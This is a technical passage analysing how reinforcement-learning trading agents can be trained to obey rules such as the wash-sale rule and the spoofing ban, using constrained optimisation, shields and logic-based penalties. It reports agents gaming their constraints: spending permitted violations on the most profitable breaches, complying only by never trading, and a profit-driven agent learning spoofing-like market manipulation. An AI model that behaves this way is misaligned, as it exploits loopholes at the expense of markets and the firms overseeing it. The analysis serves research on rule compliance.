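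The agent will also use its allowed violations where they earn the most. Suppose it gets 100 chances a year to break a rule, of which 95 would earn $50 each and 5 would earn $500 each. If the limit is five violations a year, the best policy obeys the rule 95 times and breaks it for the five $500 gains. Any multiplier between $50 and $500 produces this behaviour. A firm might accept this for its house rule on repurchases, but with a rule against manipulation, the agent would still commit the most profitable violations.

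The average number of breaches is also a poor guide to whether a given year will be free of them. If an agent has a 1% chance of a breach on each of 250 independent trading days, it averages 2.5 breaches a year, and its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Another agent might break the rule every day in 1% of years and never in the others. It has the same average, so it would meet the same limits on expected breaches, but its chance of a breach in a given year is only 1%.

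Goodall and Belardinelli consider constrained MDPs often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses because they enforce safety only in expectation, whereas their shield limits the probability of a violation. A small enough d can also keep that probability low, since the chance of at least one breach is never greater than the expected number of breaches. With d = 0.05 per year, the chance of a breach in a year is at most 5%, if the policy actually meets the limit.

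Whether a policy meets its limit on expected violations is hard to measure during training. Suppose a policy has exactly a 5% chance of a breach per simulated year, and the developer updates the multiplier after every 20 simulated years. About 36% of these batches contain no breach, so the multiplier falls. About 26% contain two or more, so it rises. These changes are due to chance, since the policy is the same each time. Larger batches reduce this problem but make each update slower.

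### Setting the limit to zero

For a prohibition, the obvious choice is d = 0. C(π) − d is then never negative, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. This works in the four-day example, where, once λ passes 1, the agent switches to the rule-abiding policy and the violations stop.

A policy network usually gives every action at least a small probability, so the agent will sometimes buy inside the repurchase window by accident. If the limit on expected violations is zero, each of these purchases raises the multiplier. The penalty may eventually outweigh any trading profit, and the agent can then do best by never selling at a loss, because that is the surest way to avoid opening the window. The theory is also weaker for a limit of zero, because Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

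A gate is simpler for purchases inside the window, since the monitor already identifies them. The constraint can then cover outcomes that no single order determines, such as how often the agent fails to complete a purchase by a deadline.

Even a successful training run involves violations, because the agent learns their consequences by committing them. Belouadah and colleagues measured how long their own method took to get back under the limit after exceeding it, using three simulated walking or running robots. The averages ranged from 2.3 to 7.5 training epochs, where an epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. A firm that kept training on live orders would break real rules during each recovery.

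The limit also applies only to the market in the simulator. Suppose a policy breaks the repurchase rule in 1% of the windows it opens. If the simulator produces five windows a year, the policy averages 0.05 breaches a year and meets its limit. In a falling market with 40 windows a year, the same policy averages 0.4 breaches a year. The multiplier is not used after training, so it cannot correct for the change.

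### Trust regions and the methods in current use

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that aims to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training. CPO solves a small constrained problem at every update instead of relying on a multiplier that adjusts gradually.

It first collects episodes with the current policy π. From these it estimates the advantage A(s, a) of each action, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state, and a cost advantage A_c(s, a) defined in the same way. It then looks for a new policy π′ with the highest expected advantage, subject to two conditions:

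- C(π) + E[A_c] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- D(π, π′) ≤ δ

The expectation uses the states that π visits and the actions that π′ would take in those states. C is a discounted total here. The left side of the cost condition is the predicted cost of the new policy, so if the current policy has 0.8 expected violations and the limit is 0.5, the predicted reduction must be at least 0.3.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed. The set of policies that satisfy D ≤ δ is the trust region. CPO stays within this region because the data come from the old policy, and predictions about a very different policy would be unreliable. *TRC* (2023) explains that CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one so that it can solve the problem quickly.

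Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit:

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the possible excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound says nothing once ε is above about 0.07.

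Newer methods such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still build on CPO, but CPO's updates take a lot of computation. Belouadah and colleagues cite evidence that simpler methods can do as well or better. The simplest common choice is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier λ to PPO, a popular training algorithm that limits each policy update by clipping. PPO-Lagrangian replaces the advantage A with A − λA_c and leaves most of the code unchanged.

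Much recent work tries to steady the multiplier λ. The PID-Lagrangian method uses a standard engineering controller to set λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated past excess, and how fast the cost is changing. The plain update uses only the accumulated excess. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the PID method to vehicles. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and treats PID as a special case. The augmented Lagrangian instead adds a squared penalty for exceeding the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this penalty with a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier.

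These controllers have their own settings, and *LOCU* (2026) reports that, with several constraints, a PID method was relatively stable only within a narrow range of them. This matters for trading because one agent may have to follow half a dozen rules that affect the same orders.

Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, adds a correction whenever the policy exceeds the limit. The correction is stronger where changing the policy barely affects the cost, and weaker where a small change has a large effect and could overshoot. They compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. CSPO stayed under the limit in all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method each exceeded it in four, mostly by a small amount. In one task where a simulated car had to reach goals, the PID method met the limit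 but returned only 6.2, compared with 27.1 for CSPO. On the HalfCheetah robot, however, a method called FOCOPS returned 2,871 within the limit, more than CSPO's 2,008.

An agent can pass a benchmark with a cost limit of 25 while incurring costs in every episode, so passing is weak evidence that it would obey a prohibition. Trading breaches would also be rarer than costs in the benchmark, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that CSPO's cost estimates may become noisy when costs are sparse.

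Goodall and Belardinelli tested a rule with the same form as the close-out rule. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine that had picked up a diver had to surface within 30 steps. The formula is G(Diver → F[0,30] Surface), and its monitor has 31 states. Their shielded agent had a low violation rate and earned more reward than an agent trained with an augmented Lagrangian. In their smaller environments, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached the required probability of safety less consistently than the shield did.

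### A signal temporal logic formula as the constraint

Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, trained a simulated two-wheeled robot to save fuel and stay in its working area while satisfying a formula. They tried two formulas, where A and B are regions of the floor:

- G[0,900](F[0,99] A ∧ F[0,99] B), which requires the robot to keep returning to both regions
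- F[0,450](G[0,49] A ∨ G[0,49] B), which requires it to reach one of them and stay there for 50 steps

Checking whether the robot has recently visited both regions requires its last 100 states, or 300 numbers. Ikemoto and Ushio reduced this input to five numbers by keeping only the current state and one number per region for how recently the robot was there. These recency numbers are much like the countdown for a repurchase window. Without this reduction, the robot made no progress on the returning formula.

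Ikemoto and Ushio constrained an expected discounted score instead of directly constraining the probability of satisfying the formula. For the returning formula, each step scores about 0 if the recent states meet the condition and −1 if they don't, and the expected discounted total has to be at least −40. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot scores −40 if it fails at roughly the first 50 steps and never again. Some early failures are unavoidable because the robot starts outside both regions. But failing at all of the last 500 steps would lower the score by only 0.7. A policy can therefore meet the threshold and still violate the formula, so they reported the success rate separately.

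The agent trained for 600,000 steps in each of ten runs. When it had to learn the formula and save fuel from the start, it rarely satisfied the returning formula by chance. The multiplier then grew so large that the agent almost ignored fuel, and it approached the threshold only slowly. On the staying formula, it remained far below the threshold. In other runs, the agent spent the first 300,000 steps learning only the formula. It then got close to the threshold for both formulas and improved its reward afterward.

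The learning algorithm also mattered. On the returning formula, two algorithms that guard against overestimating future rewards met the threshold, while an older one without this safeguard ended far below it. Overestimating is especially harmful here because it makes the agent appear more compliant than it is.

Learning to satisfy the formula first would probably work poorly for the repurchase rule, which an agent can satisfy by never trading. This approach might help with a close-out duty, where the agent has to discover a sequence of purchases that meets the deadline.

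*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) addresses longer and more complex tasks. It splits a formula into goals with specific times, such as reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120, and rewards the agent for progress towards each one. It also learns which timetables are likely to succeed. In five simulated environments, it improved the success rate by 31.6% on average over the best competing method.

However, TGPO maximises the chance of completing the task, with no separate profit objective or limit on violations. As presented, it also leaves out formulas that contain "or" or have the form G(F …), though Meng and colleagues say that extra variables could represent them. The restriction excludes both of Ikemoto and Ushio's formulas, as well as the repurchase and close-out rules, because "if–then" is a form of "or".

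### Which formulas an agent can learn from a finite sample

All of these methods learn from a limited number of episodes. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when a limited sample can support a guarantee. In every environment, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must learn a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

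They prove this is possible only for finitary formulas, whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. "Always" and "eventually" without time bounds are not finitary.

To put their counterexample in trading terms, suppose an agent has a stuck order and two commands for clearing it, and has to keep trying one of them. On each try, one command clears the order with probability p, while the other causes an irreversible breach with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which command is which, and its rule is never to cause the breach.

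If nothing has happened after N tries in a simulator, the agent can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. The probability of seeing nothing is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so keeping the chance of a wrong choice below δ requires

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 tries if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of tries is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with existing algorithms, which needed far more samples as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

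*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents one of these algorithms and proves that it converges to a policy with the highest possible chance of satisfying the formula. The two results are compatible because convergence guarantees the right policy eventually but does not establish when it is safe to stop training.

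A time limit removes the problem. If the episode lasts 250 steps, the wrong command causes a breach with probability at most 250p. When p is below 0.00004, this is less than 1%, so even the wrong command is within ε = 0.01 of the best policy. When p is larger, about 40,000 tries are enough to keep the chance of choosing the wrong command below 10%.

The repurchase rule, G(SellAtLoss → G[0,30] ¬Buy), is not finitary despite its 30-day window, because the outer "always" has no time bound and the agent could break the rule after any number of years. The rule becomes finitary when the episode has a fixed length. For example, if the rule covers sales in the first 250 days, the first 280 days determine whether the agent has complied. The same applies to a close-out rule with a fixed deadline. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the fixed period.

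Even when a problem is learnable in this sense, learning it can still require an impractical amount of data. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how many visits to each state-action pair are sufficient for a version of their shield that learns a model. The number is proportional to (H/ε)² times the number of states times a logarithmic term, where H is how many steps ahead the shield must look and ε is the permitted error. With H = 30 and ε = 0.01, (H/ε)² alone is 9 million. A trading agent may never see the same state-action pair twice, so it would need a neural network, which these guarantees do not cover.

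## Differentiable logic penalties and the wash-sale experiment

Constrained training relies on breaches the agent commits in a simulator. If a policy buys inside the repurchase window once in a thousand episodes, most batches of training data contain no penalty. A differentiable penalty turns the formula into a smooth function of the policy's probabilities. The training program can then calculate how changing each probability would reduce the violation, even before any breach occurs.

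Modal Logical Neural Networks, or MLNNs, are one way to do this. *Modal Logical Neural Networks* (Sulc, 2025) proposed them as a general method, and *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2026) revised it. In March 2026 Sulc applied the method to a trading agent and the wash-sale rule. That experiment is one of the few on a real financial rule, but it is very small.

### Future steps as possible worlds

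Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, evaluates formulas over a set of possible worlds. An accessibility relation specifies which worlds are accessible from each world, and □φ ("necessarily φ") is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. If the worlds are time steps, and the steps accessible from step t are those from t to t + 30, then □¬Buy means the same as G[0,30] ¬Buy. An MLNN can learn the accessibility relation from data, but Sulc fixes it for the wash-sale rule because the order of the days is known.

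As in Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors, truth values range from 0 to 1 and ¬φ has the value 1 − φ. The value of Buy at a future step can therefore be the probability that the policy will buy then. The value of φ → ψ is min(1, 1 − φ + ψ).

A "necessity neuron" computes □φ at world w:

□φ(w) = softmin over all w′ of [1 − A(w, w′) + φ(w′)]

A(w, w′) is 1 if w′ is accessible from w and 0 if it is not. An accessible step therefore contributes its own truth value, while an inaccessible one contributes at least 1 and has little effect. The soft minimum is

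softmin(x) = −τ log Σ exp(−xᵢ/τ)

where τ is the temperature, 0.1 by default. For truth values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the three exponentials are about 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.3679. Their sum is 0.3683, and the soft minimum is about 0.10, almost the same as the ordinary minimum. The advantage of the soft version is that its gradient reaches every step, whereas the ordinary minimum changes only with the lowest value.

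The neuron also returns a weighted average of the same values, with the most weight on the lowest. Sulc and Naddour prove that the true minimum lies between the soft minimum and this average. In the example, both bounds are about 0.10.

### From a contradiction to a gradient

Training minimises a sum:

total loss = task loss + β × contradiction loss

The task loss measures how badly the agent does its job, and could be the negative of its expected profit. The contradiction loss measures how far the rules are violated. For a rule of the form φ → ψ, it is max(0, φ − ψ), which *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) derives from the truth value of the implication.

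Suppose the policy will sell at a loss today with probability 0.8, and buy on the next three days with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The values of ¬Buy are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so □¬Buy is about 0.10 and the contradiction is 0.70. Training can reduce the contradiction by making either the sale or the third day's purchase less likely, and lowering either probability by one percentage point reduces it by about 0.01. The other two purchases have almost no effect, because the third day has 99.9% of the weight in the soft minimum. Training will favor whichever change raises the task loss less, so if the purchases are very profitable, the agent will give up the sale.

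β is a weight on violations, like the multiplier in constrained training, but it follows a schedule that the developer sets in advance instead of rising until the agent meets a limit.

At the moment of the sale, the calculation needs the probabilities of future purchases. These are easy to get if prices are the same in every run, because a policy can then be a short table of probabilities, one row per step. In a real market, the probability of buying 20 days from now depends on prices that nobody knows yet. The developer would have to simulate many possible futures and carry the gradient back through them, or estimate the gradient by sampling, which removes much of the method's advantage. Sulc describes the gradient as flowing back from the future step to the present one, but does not explain how the experiment obtained the future probabilities.

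### How a long window distorts the penalty

For n steps, the soft minimum can be as much as τ log n below the true minimum. If each of thirty steps has a truth value of 0.99, the soft minimum is about 0.65 with τ = 0.1 and about 0.92 with τ = 0.02. For an agent that decides once a minute, the window has about 8,190 steps, and the soft minimum with τ = 0.1 falls to 0.09. The rule then appears almost completely violated, even though a purchase is unlikely at any single step.

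The error can also penalise sales that comply with the rule. For example, an agent may be certain to sell at a loss and certain not to buy for the next 30 days. The soft minimum of thirty values of 1 is 0.66, so a training loss based on it gives this agent a penalty of 0.34. The agent already buys nothing in that period, so training can only push it to sell at a loss less often, which the rule doesn't require.

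A loss based on the weighted average gives the same agent no penalty, but it can make the penalty too small when an agent might buy. If the agent has a 20% chance of buying on one day and no chance on the other 29, the true minimum is 0.80 and the weighted average is about 0.96, so the penalty is 0.04 instead of 0.20. The standard loss in Sulc's 2026 tutorial uses the weighted average, though some of its examples do not.

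Lowering the temperature reduces both errors. To keep the soft minimum within 0.05 of the true one over thirty steps, τ must be at most 0.05 / log 30, or about 0.015. Sulc met this problem in a tutorial example about warehouse robots, where the formulas ranged over 70 possible arrangements of boxes. At τ = 0.1 the soft minimum could be 0.42 too low, so he reduced τ to 0.02 during training. But at a low temperature, nearly all of the gradient goes to the worst step, so training may remove forbidden purchases one at a time.

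None of these figures is the probability of compliance. If an agent has a 1% chance of buying on each of thirty independent days, the probability that it never buys is about 0.74, but the ordinary minimum is 0.99 because it depends only on the worst day. In a constrained MDP, a firm can limit the expected number of violations, but a limit on the contradiction loss could not be interpreted that way.

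Other differentiable logics handle time better. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) uses the robustness of a signal temporal logic formula as a loss and allows unequal gaps between records. It subtracts the elapsed time from the window as it moves from one record to the next. If an agent sells at a loss on Friday and the next record is on Monday, the window changes from [0, 30] to [−3, 27], so it still ends on the right calendar date. Chevallier and colleagues used a theorem prover to check both the robustness calculation and its derivative, and generated the code automatically. This guards against a faulty penalty, but a network trained with a correct one can still break the rule. They contrast their approach with methods that guarantee compliance by modifying the network's output, as a shield that projects orders does.

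### The wash-sale experiment

Sulc reports a nine-action sequence for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and another for an agent trained with the MLNN penalty. B is a purchase, S is a sale, and the dot appears to mean that the agent did nothing.

| Agent | Actions | Profit | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | BBSBBBBBB | 17.96 | 1 |
| MLNN, β raised from 0 to 2 | BB.BBBBBB | 12.86 | 0 |

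The MLNN agent earned 5.10 less than the unrestricted agent, a drop of about 28%. Their actions differ only at step 3, where the MLNN agent waited instead of selling. Sulc calls this a proof-of-concept simulation and gives no prices, learning algorithm or number of training runs. The unrestricted agent's count of one violation also depends on how the monitor handles repeated breaches. The agent bought at all six steps after its loss sale, so a monitor that returned to its countdown after each breach would have recorded six violations.

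The wash-sale experiment probably used the soft minimum, but this isn't certain. Sulc attributes the result to a necessity neuron, which uses a soft minimum in both general papers. But the finance paper gives the formula only in an appendix about another model, which reviews contracts and learned a temperature of 0.02. It gives neither a formula nor a temperature for the trading agent. The code library, PyPI's *torchmodal*, implements "always" as □ over a temporal accessibility relation, but its ten listed examples don't include the wash-sale experiment. If the agent did use the soft minimum, the distortion was modest, because at most seven steps of the window fell within the run, and at τ = 0.1 the error would be no more than about 0.2.

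The value of β is harder to explain. If the task loss were simply minus the profit, the penalty would have to exceed 5.10 to make the compliant sequence better. With β = 2, the contradiction loss would then have to exceed 2.55, yet a single violated formula contributes at most 1. Either the task loss was on a different scale from the reported profit, or the contradiction loss added up several terms, or training settled on a policy that did not minimize the combined loss. A developer reusing the method could not tell from β = 2 how profitable a breach it would deter.

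Another simulation in the same paper suggests that the penalty can make an agent too cautious. The MLNN divides a portfolio between a bond returning 2% and a risky asset that returns 10% in normal times and loses 50% in a crash. A rule requires the portfolio to keep at least 90% of its value in every scenario. The MLNN put 95% in bonds, for an expected return of 2.27%, and would have kept 99% of the portfolio's value in a crash. But a portfolio with about 23% in the risky asset also satisfies the rule, and on Sulc's figures its expected return is about 3.15%. The trading agent could also have given up more return than its rule required.

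### Reshaping or blocking

Sulc says the trading result demonstrates "strategic reshaping rather than simple blocking". This claim has some merit. A gate on the unrestricted agent would have let it sell at step 3 and then blocked it from buying, giving BBS followed by six idle steps. The MLNN agent gave up the sale and kept its purchases. In the earlier four-day example, an agent trained with the rule in place learned something similar.

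However, a simple filter that replaces every loss sale with waiting could have produced the same result. If the unrestricted agent otherwise acted as before, its actions would be BB.BBBBBB, and its profit at the same prices would be 12.86. We therefore can't tell from one pair of sequences whether the agent changed its strategy or just lost one action. An agent trained with a shield or a constraint might also have found this sequence, or a better one, but Sulc compares the MLNN only with the unrestricted agent.

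The run is also too short to test the rule properly. It has nine steps and the window is 30 steps, so once the agent sold at a loss, it could not buy the shares back without breaking the rule. An investor who wants both the deduction and the shares would normally wait out the window and then buy back, but the agent never had that option. The final sequence contains no sales, so the agent complied only because it never triggered the rule.

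Sulc discusses the same problem in his tutorial, using a traffic rule as an example. An agent can satisfy "never drive through a red light" by never driving, so he adds examples of permitted driving to the training data. A trading test would also need situations where selling at a loss is the better choice even if the agent has to wait 30 days before buying again.

It is also unclear how much the modal logic contributed. Sulc and Naddour accept that □ is essentially a soft minimum and consider the learned accessibility relation their main contribution, but the wash-sale rule uses a fixed relation. According to the tutorial, as the temperature approaches zero, a plain sum of the violations at each step reaches zero in exactly the same cases for this kind of rule. A developer could therefore try a much simpler penalty, such as the probability of selling at a loss multiplied by the total probability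 of buying in the window.

The best evidence that the modal operators help with a fixed relation comes from graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. The MLNN solved 29 of 30 puzzles, compared with 18 for the same solver using a simple quadratic penalty. But a neural network designed for relational data also solved 29. A penalty based on ordinary propositional logic solved 26, which was not significantly different from the MLNN's result. The soft minimum may make training easier, but the wash-sale experiment does not test this.

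A fairer test would use episodes of several months, many price series and repeated training runs. It would compare the MLNN with a simple penalty, a shield and PPO-Lagrangian on the same market, and record how often each agent sold at a loss and then waited for the wash-sale window to end before buying back. Even if the MLNN did best, it could still break the rule, because β only penalizes violations during training.

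### Which rule the formula represents

Sulc describes "washing" as selling and immediately repurchasing to manipulate volume or tax liability, which conflates the wash-sale rule with the ban on wash trades. Manipulating volume is the purpose of a wash trade, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent was trading with itself. The ban on wash trades also has no 30-day window, so an agent could satisfy Sulc's formula and still make wash trades, for example by trading with itself at a profit.

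The formula also leaves out half of the tax rule, because it covers only purchases after the sale. The unrestricted agent bought at steps 1 and 2 and sold at step 3. If each action trades one lot and each step is a day, the agent still held a lot bought within the previous 30 days when it sold the other at a loss. Under Section 1091, it would then have to postpone the deduction even if it never bought again, but Sulc's formula would accept these three trades followed by six idle steps.

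### A tax cost or a prohibition

Sulc treats the repurchase as prohibited by regulation, but section 1091 usually only postpones a deduction. A developer could therefore include the tax effect in the reward and let the agent decide whether to buy back.

In the earlier tax example, selling a $100 share for $90 saves $3 in tax. The cost of buying back inside the window depends on what happens next.

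| After the loss sale | When the $3 arrives | Cost at 5% interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No purchase inside the window | this tax year | none |
| Buys back, sells for good later the same tax year | this tax year | none |
| Buys back, sells for good a year later | next tax year | about $0.14 |
| Buys back in an individual retirement account | never | $3.00 |

If buying back early would earn an average of $0.50 a share, a prohibition gives up that gain to avoid a cost of $0.14 or nothing. The right reward also removes the incentive to sell and immediately rebuy after every dip, because the repurchase postpones the deduction and the agent only pays trading fees. The agent could still sell when it expects the price to fall, and buy back after it has fallen.

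The unrestricted agent's extra 5.10 could have come from a wrongly credited tax deduction or from price changes. If the simulator wrongly credited an immediate deduction, part of the 17.96 profit was not real, and correcting the tax calculation might have been enough to stop the repurchase. If the profit came from price changes, the agent was making a lawful trade, and the trade's tax cost could have been small. Sulc doesn't say whether the profits account for tax.

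However, the reward is hard to get right because the simulator needs the date and cost basis of each lot, the taxpayer's rate and other gains, and purchases in accounts that the agent can't see. A mistake in any of these can give the agent a new way to earn reward without making money. The countdown needs far less information, and a compliance officer can check it from trade dates and a record of which sales made a loss.

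Discounting also makes the agent overestimate the cost of a wash sale. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trading day, a deduction that arrives 250 trading days later is worth only 8% of its value to the agent. The agent would value the postponed $3 at $0.24 and avoid a repurchase as though it cost $2.76, about 19 times the true cost. The error is larger if the episode ends before the final sale, because the deduction then never arrives. The developer can fix both problems by crediting the full $3 at the time of the loss sale and charging the estimated cost of the delay when the agent buys back, but must then guess how long the agent will hold the new shares.

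For one taxable account with complete records, the reward should include the tax cost. Banning the repurchase makes more sense if it might happen in a retirement account, if the firm can't see all of the taxpayer's accounts, or if the firm has promised clients their deductions this year. A firm can also combine the two by applying a tax cost to ordinary repurchases and banning those that would permanently lose the deduction. Wash trades need a ban in every case because they are illegal.

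## Rules that depend on intent, and the example of spoofing

The bans on wash trades and spoofing both depend on intent, which a trace of orders and fills does not record. Researchers have studied spoofing more than wash trades, partly because a simulated agent rewarded only for profit learned to do something very like it.

### Why no formula over orders matches the ban

The argument against encoding the ban has three premises:

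1. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it executes.
2. Two traders can send identical orders, one with that intent and one without it.
3. A formula over orders and fills has the same truth value on identical traces.

If all three are true, any such formula misjudges one of the two traders.

The first premise comes from the Commodity Exchange Act. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) also cites guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, that reckless trading is not spoofing. So a trader who carelessly posts and withdraws orders has not broken this particular rule, even if the orders confuse others.

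For the second premise, suppose two traders each bid for 50 oil contracts at $69.98 a barrel and cancel three seconds later. One wanted the oil but cancelled because of bad news, while the other never wanted it. A longer record might distinguish them, for instance if the second trader does this a hundred times, always just after selling. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal fault in AI systems, points out that courts infer intent from patterns of conduct. But honest market makers often show the same pattern, so it makes the intent more likely without proving it. The argument therefore rules out only an exact formula, and an approximate one could still be useful.

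Byrd gives an example that is easy to mistake for support of the second premise. He arranges the same eight actions in two ways. In one, the trader sells while its own buy orders are on display, then cancels them. In the other, it has no buy orders open when it sells. Only the first looks like spoofing, but the two traces differ, so a temporal formula can separate them:

G ∀o ((Sell ∧ OpenBuy(o)) → ¬F Cancel(o))

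The agent may not sell while it has an open buy order that it later cancels. The first sequence violates this rule and the second satisfies it.

The third premise follows from the definition of a formula. A developer could add a proposition IntendsToCancel to the trace, but the labelling function would then have to supply its value. The labelling function also had to supply which securities are "substantially identical", but a tax adviser could fill in that table beforehand. Nobody can list in advance which future orders an agent will intend to cancel.

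### Stricter formulas

A firm's own rules can forbid more than the law does. The formula above could be one such rule, but it would be expensive for a market maker. Suppose the agent bids for 50 contracts at $69.98 and offers 50 at $70.02. Someone takes the offer, and the price then drops to $69.90. Under the formula, the agent can no longer withdraw its bid, so another trader can sell it 50 contracts of 1,000 barrels each at 8 cents a barrel above the new price, which would cost the agent $4,000.

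A minimum waiting time, G ∀o (Bid(o) → G[0,k] ¬Cancel(o)), limits this exposure to k steps. It is still too strict for the market maker, but it is also too lenient because a trader can plan from the start to cancel at step k + 1. Under the statute's wording, even an order that fills can be spoofing if the trader meant to cancel it before it filled, and the trace then contains no cancellation.

Alerts based on order patterns have the same limits. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the alerts in *TradeGauntlet* "do not estimate intent". In their tests, a learned detector also flagged 15% of a large legitimate market maker's sessions.

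An order formula can exclude spoofing completely only by banning waiting orders, which leaves the agent with nothing to cancel. If the formula permits any waiting order, a trader who intends to spoof could produce a permitted trace. Whether a given agent would do so depends on its policy.

### Looking for intent in the policy

A firm can rerun its agent's policy as often as it likes, which a court cannot do with a human trader's decision. This suggests defining intent through the agent's policy instead of its orders. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sets out what such a definition would require. He calls the problem of training agents to obey the law "legal safety" and sorts laws by what a checker must be able to express.

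Ashton calls the repurchase rule an action sequence law, which can be expressed with temporal operators alone. The UK regulator's ban on algorithms that create or contribute to disorderly markets also requires a way to express causation, because a market can become disorderly without the agent contributing. For laws about intent, a logic must express time, probability, causation and intent. Ashton knew of temporal logics that cover the first three, but none that expresses intent. He argues that to judge whether an agent has broken such a law, a checker needs the agent's policy and a causal model of the environment, and perhaps the agent's reward function or value estimates.

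Under his definition, an agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the agent desires it. The first condition is easy to test for a cancelled bid. If the policy cancels 97 of every 100 such bids in a simulator, cancellation was foreseeable. However, a market maker's policy might produce the same figure, so a finding of intent depends on whether the agent desired the cancellation.

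One possible test is to hide the bid from the other traders. Suppose a bid costs $5 in fees, earns $2 on average from fills, and earns another $30 because other traders react to it and raise the price of shares the agent already holds. The bid makes $27 when other traders can see it but loses $3 when they can't, so an agent retrained with the bid hidden would stop posting it. This would be good evidence that the agent never placed the bid for the fill. Nandi and colleagues compute a related figure, the difference in a trader's wealth with and without a price reaction, and caution that it is not a legal measure.

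The test's accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated traders react. It also looks for an effect on prices, whereas the statute defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. The test would miss spoofing meant to overload a quotation system or delay other people's trades, both of which the CFTC's guidance lists as reasons for spoofing.

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also analyses intent through the policy. It models the agent as a policy in an MDP and uses a model checker to calculate the relevant probabilities. Intent is easier to analyse in older symbolic agents because they derive each decision from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which a reinforcement learning policy lacks.

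Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent can act with intent even if it merely looks up its actions, which some people would dispute. They compare agents trained without a model of the world to people acting from habit, whose actions can still be intentional. They also cite a legal definition by Duff that doesn't require planning. Under this definition, someone acts with intent if they want an outcome, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

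Even if they are right, the intent may be hard to find. Q-learning stores one number for posting a bid, the sum of the value of a possible fill and the value of moving the price. We can't tell from that number which of the two made the bid attractive. Ashton and Franklin accept that explaining an agent's intent does require a model. Any definition of intent would also have to satisfy a court, and common law courts have often left the term undefined.

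### Learning to recognise spoofing from examples

Byrd instead trains a recogniser, a classifier that scores from 0 to 1 how much a sequence of orders resembles spoofing. Its only input is the orders, so two identical sequences still get the same score whatever the traders intended. The advantage is that nobody has to write down what spoofing looks like.

Byrd ran his experiment, which he presented at a conference in 2022 and released as a preprint in 2023, in an open-source market simulator. The market had 1,000 traders with private valuations of the stock and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the balance of orders in the book, which made those ten vulnerable to spoofing. Byrd added a trader that he had programmed to spoof, then cut the traders' records into sequences of 20 actions. About 3.2% of the 2.6 million sequences came from the spoofer, and he labelled those as spoofing.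 The labels therefore reflect intent, which Byrd knew because he had written the program, but which is not labelled in real market data.

The recogniser used only two features of each action, whether it placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. On test data, it missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms, or about 7 per 100,000 innocent sequences. If only one sequence in 100,000 were spoofing, which could be closer to the rate in a real market, about seven of every eight alarms would be false. The task was also fairly easy because the traders Byrd lists do not include a dedicated market maker, so the recogniser rarely had to tell spoofing from frequent lawful cancellation.

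Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent. It observed up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, and had six actions, including posting a buy order just below the market and cancelling all open orders. Its reward was trading profit minus a small fee per request. In each of ten runs, Byrd trained the agent for ten simulated days and tested it on ten more.

He used the recogniser to guide the agent in two ways. The first, reward shaping, multiplies the reward for closing a profitable position by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the recogniser's score for the last 20 actions. A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.8 earns a reward of $200. Unlike a fixed penalty, this deduction grows with the profit. But the agent keeps part of the reward whenever the score is below 1, so a very profitable sequence with a moderate score can still be worth learning.

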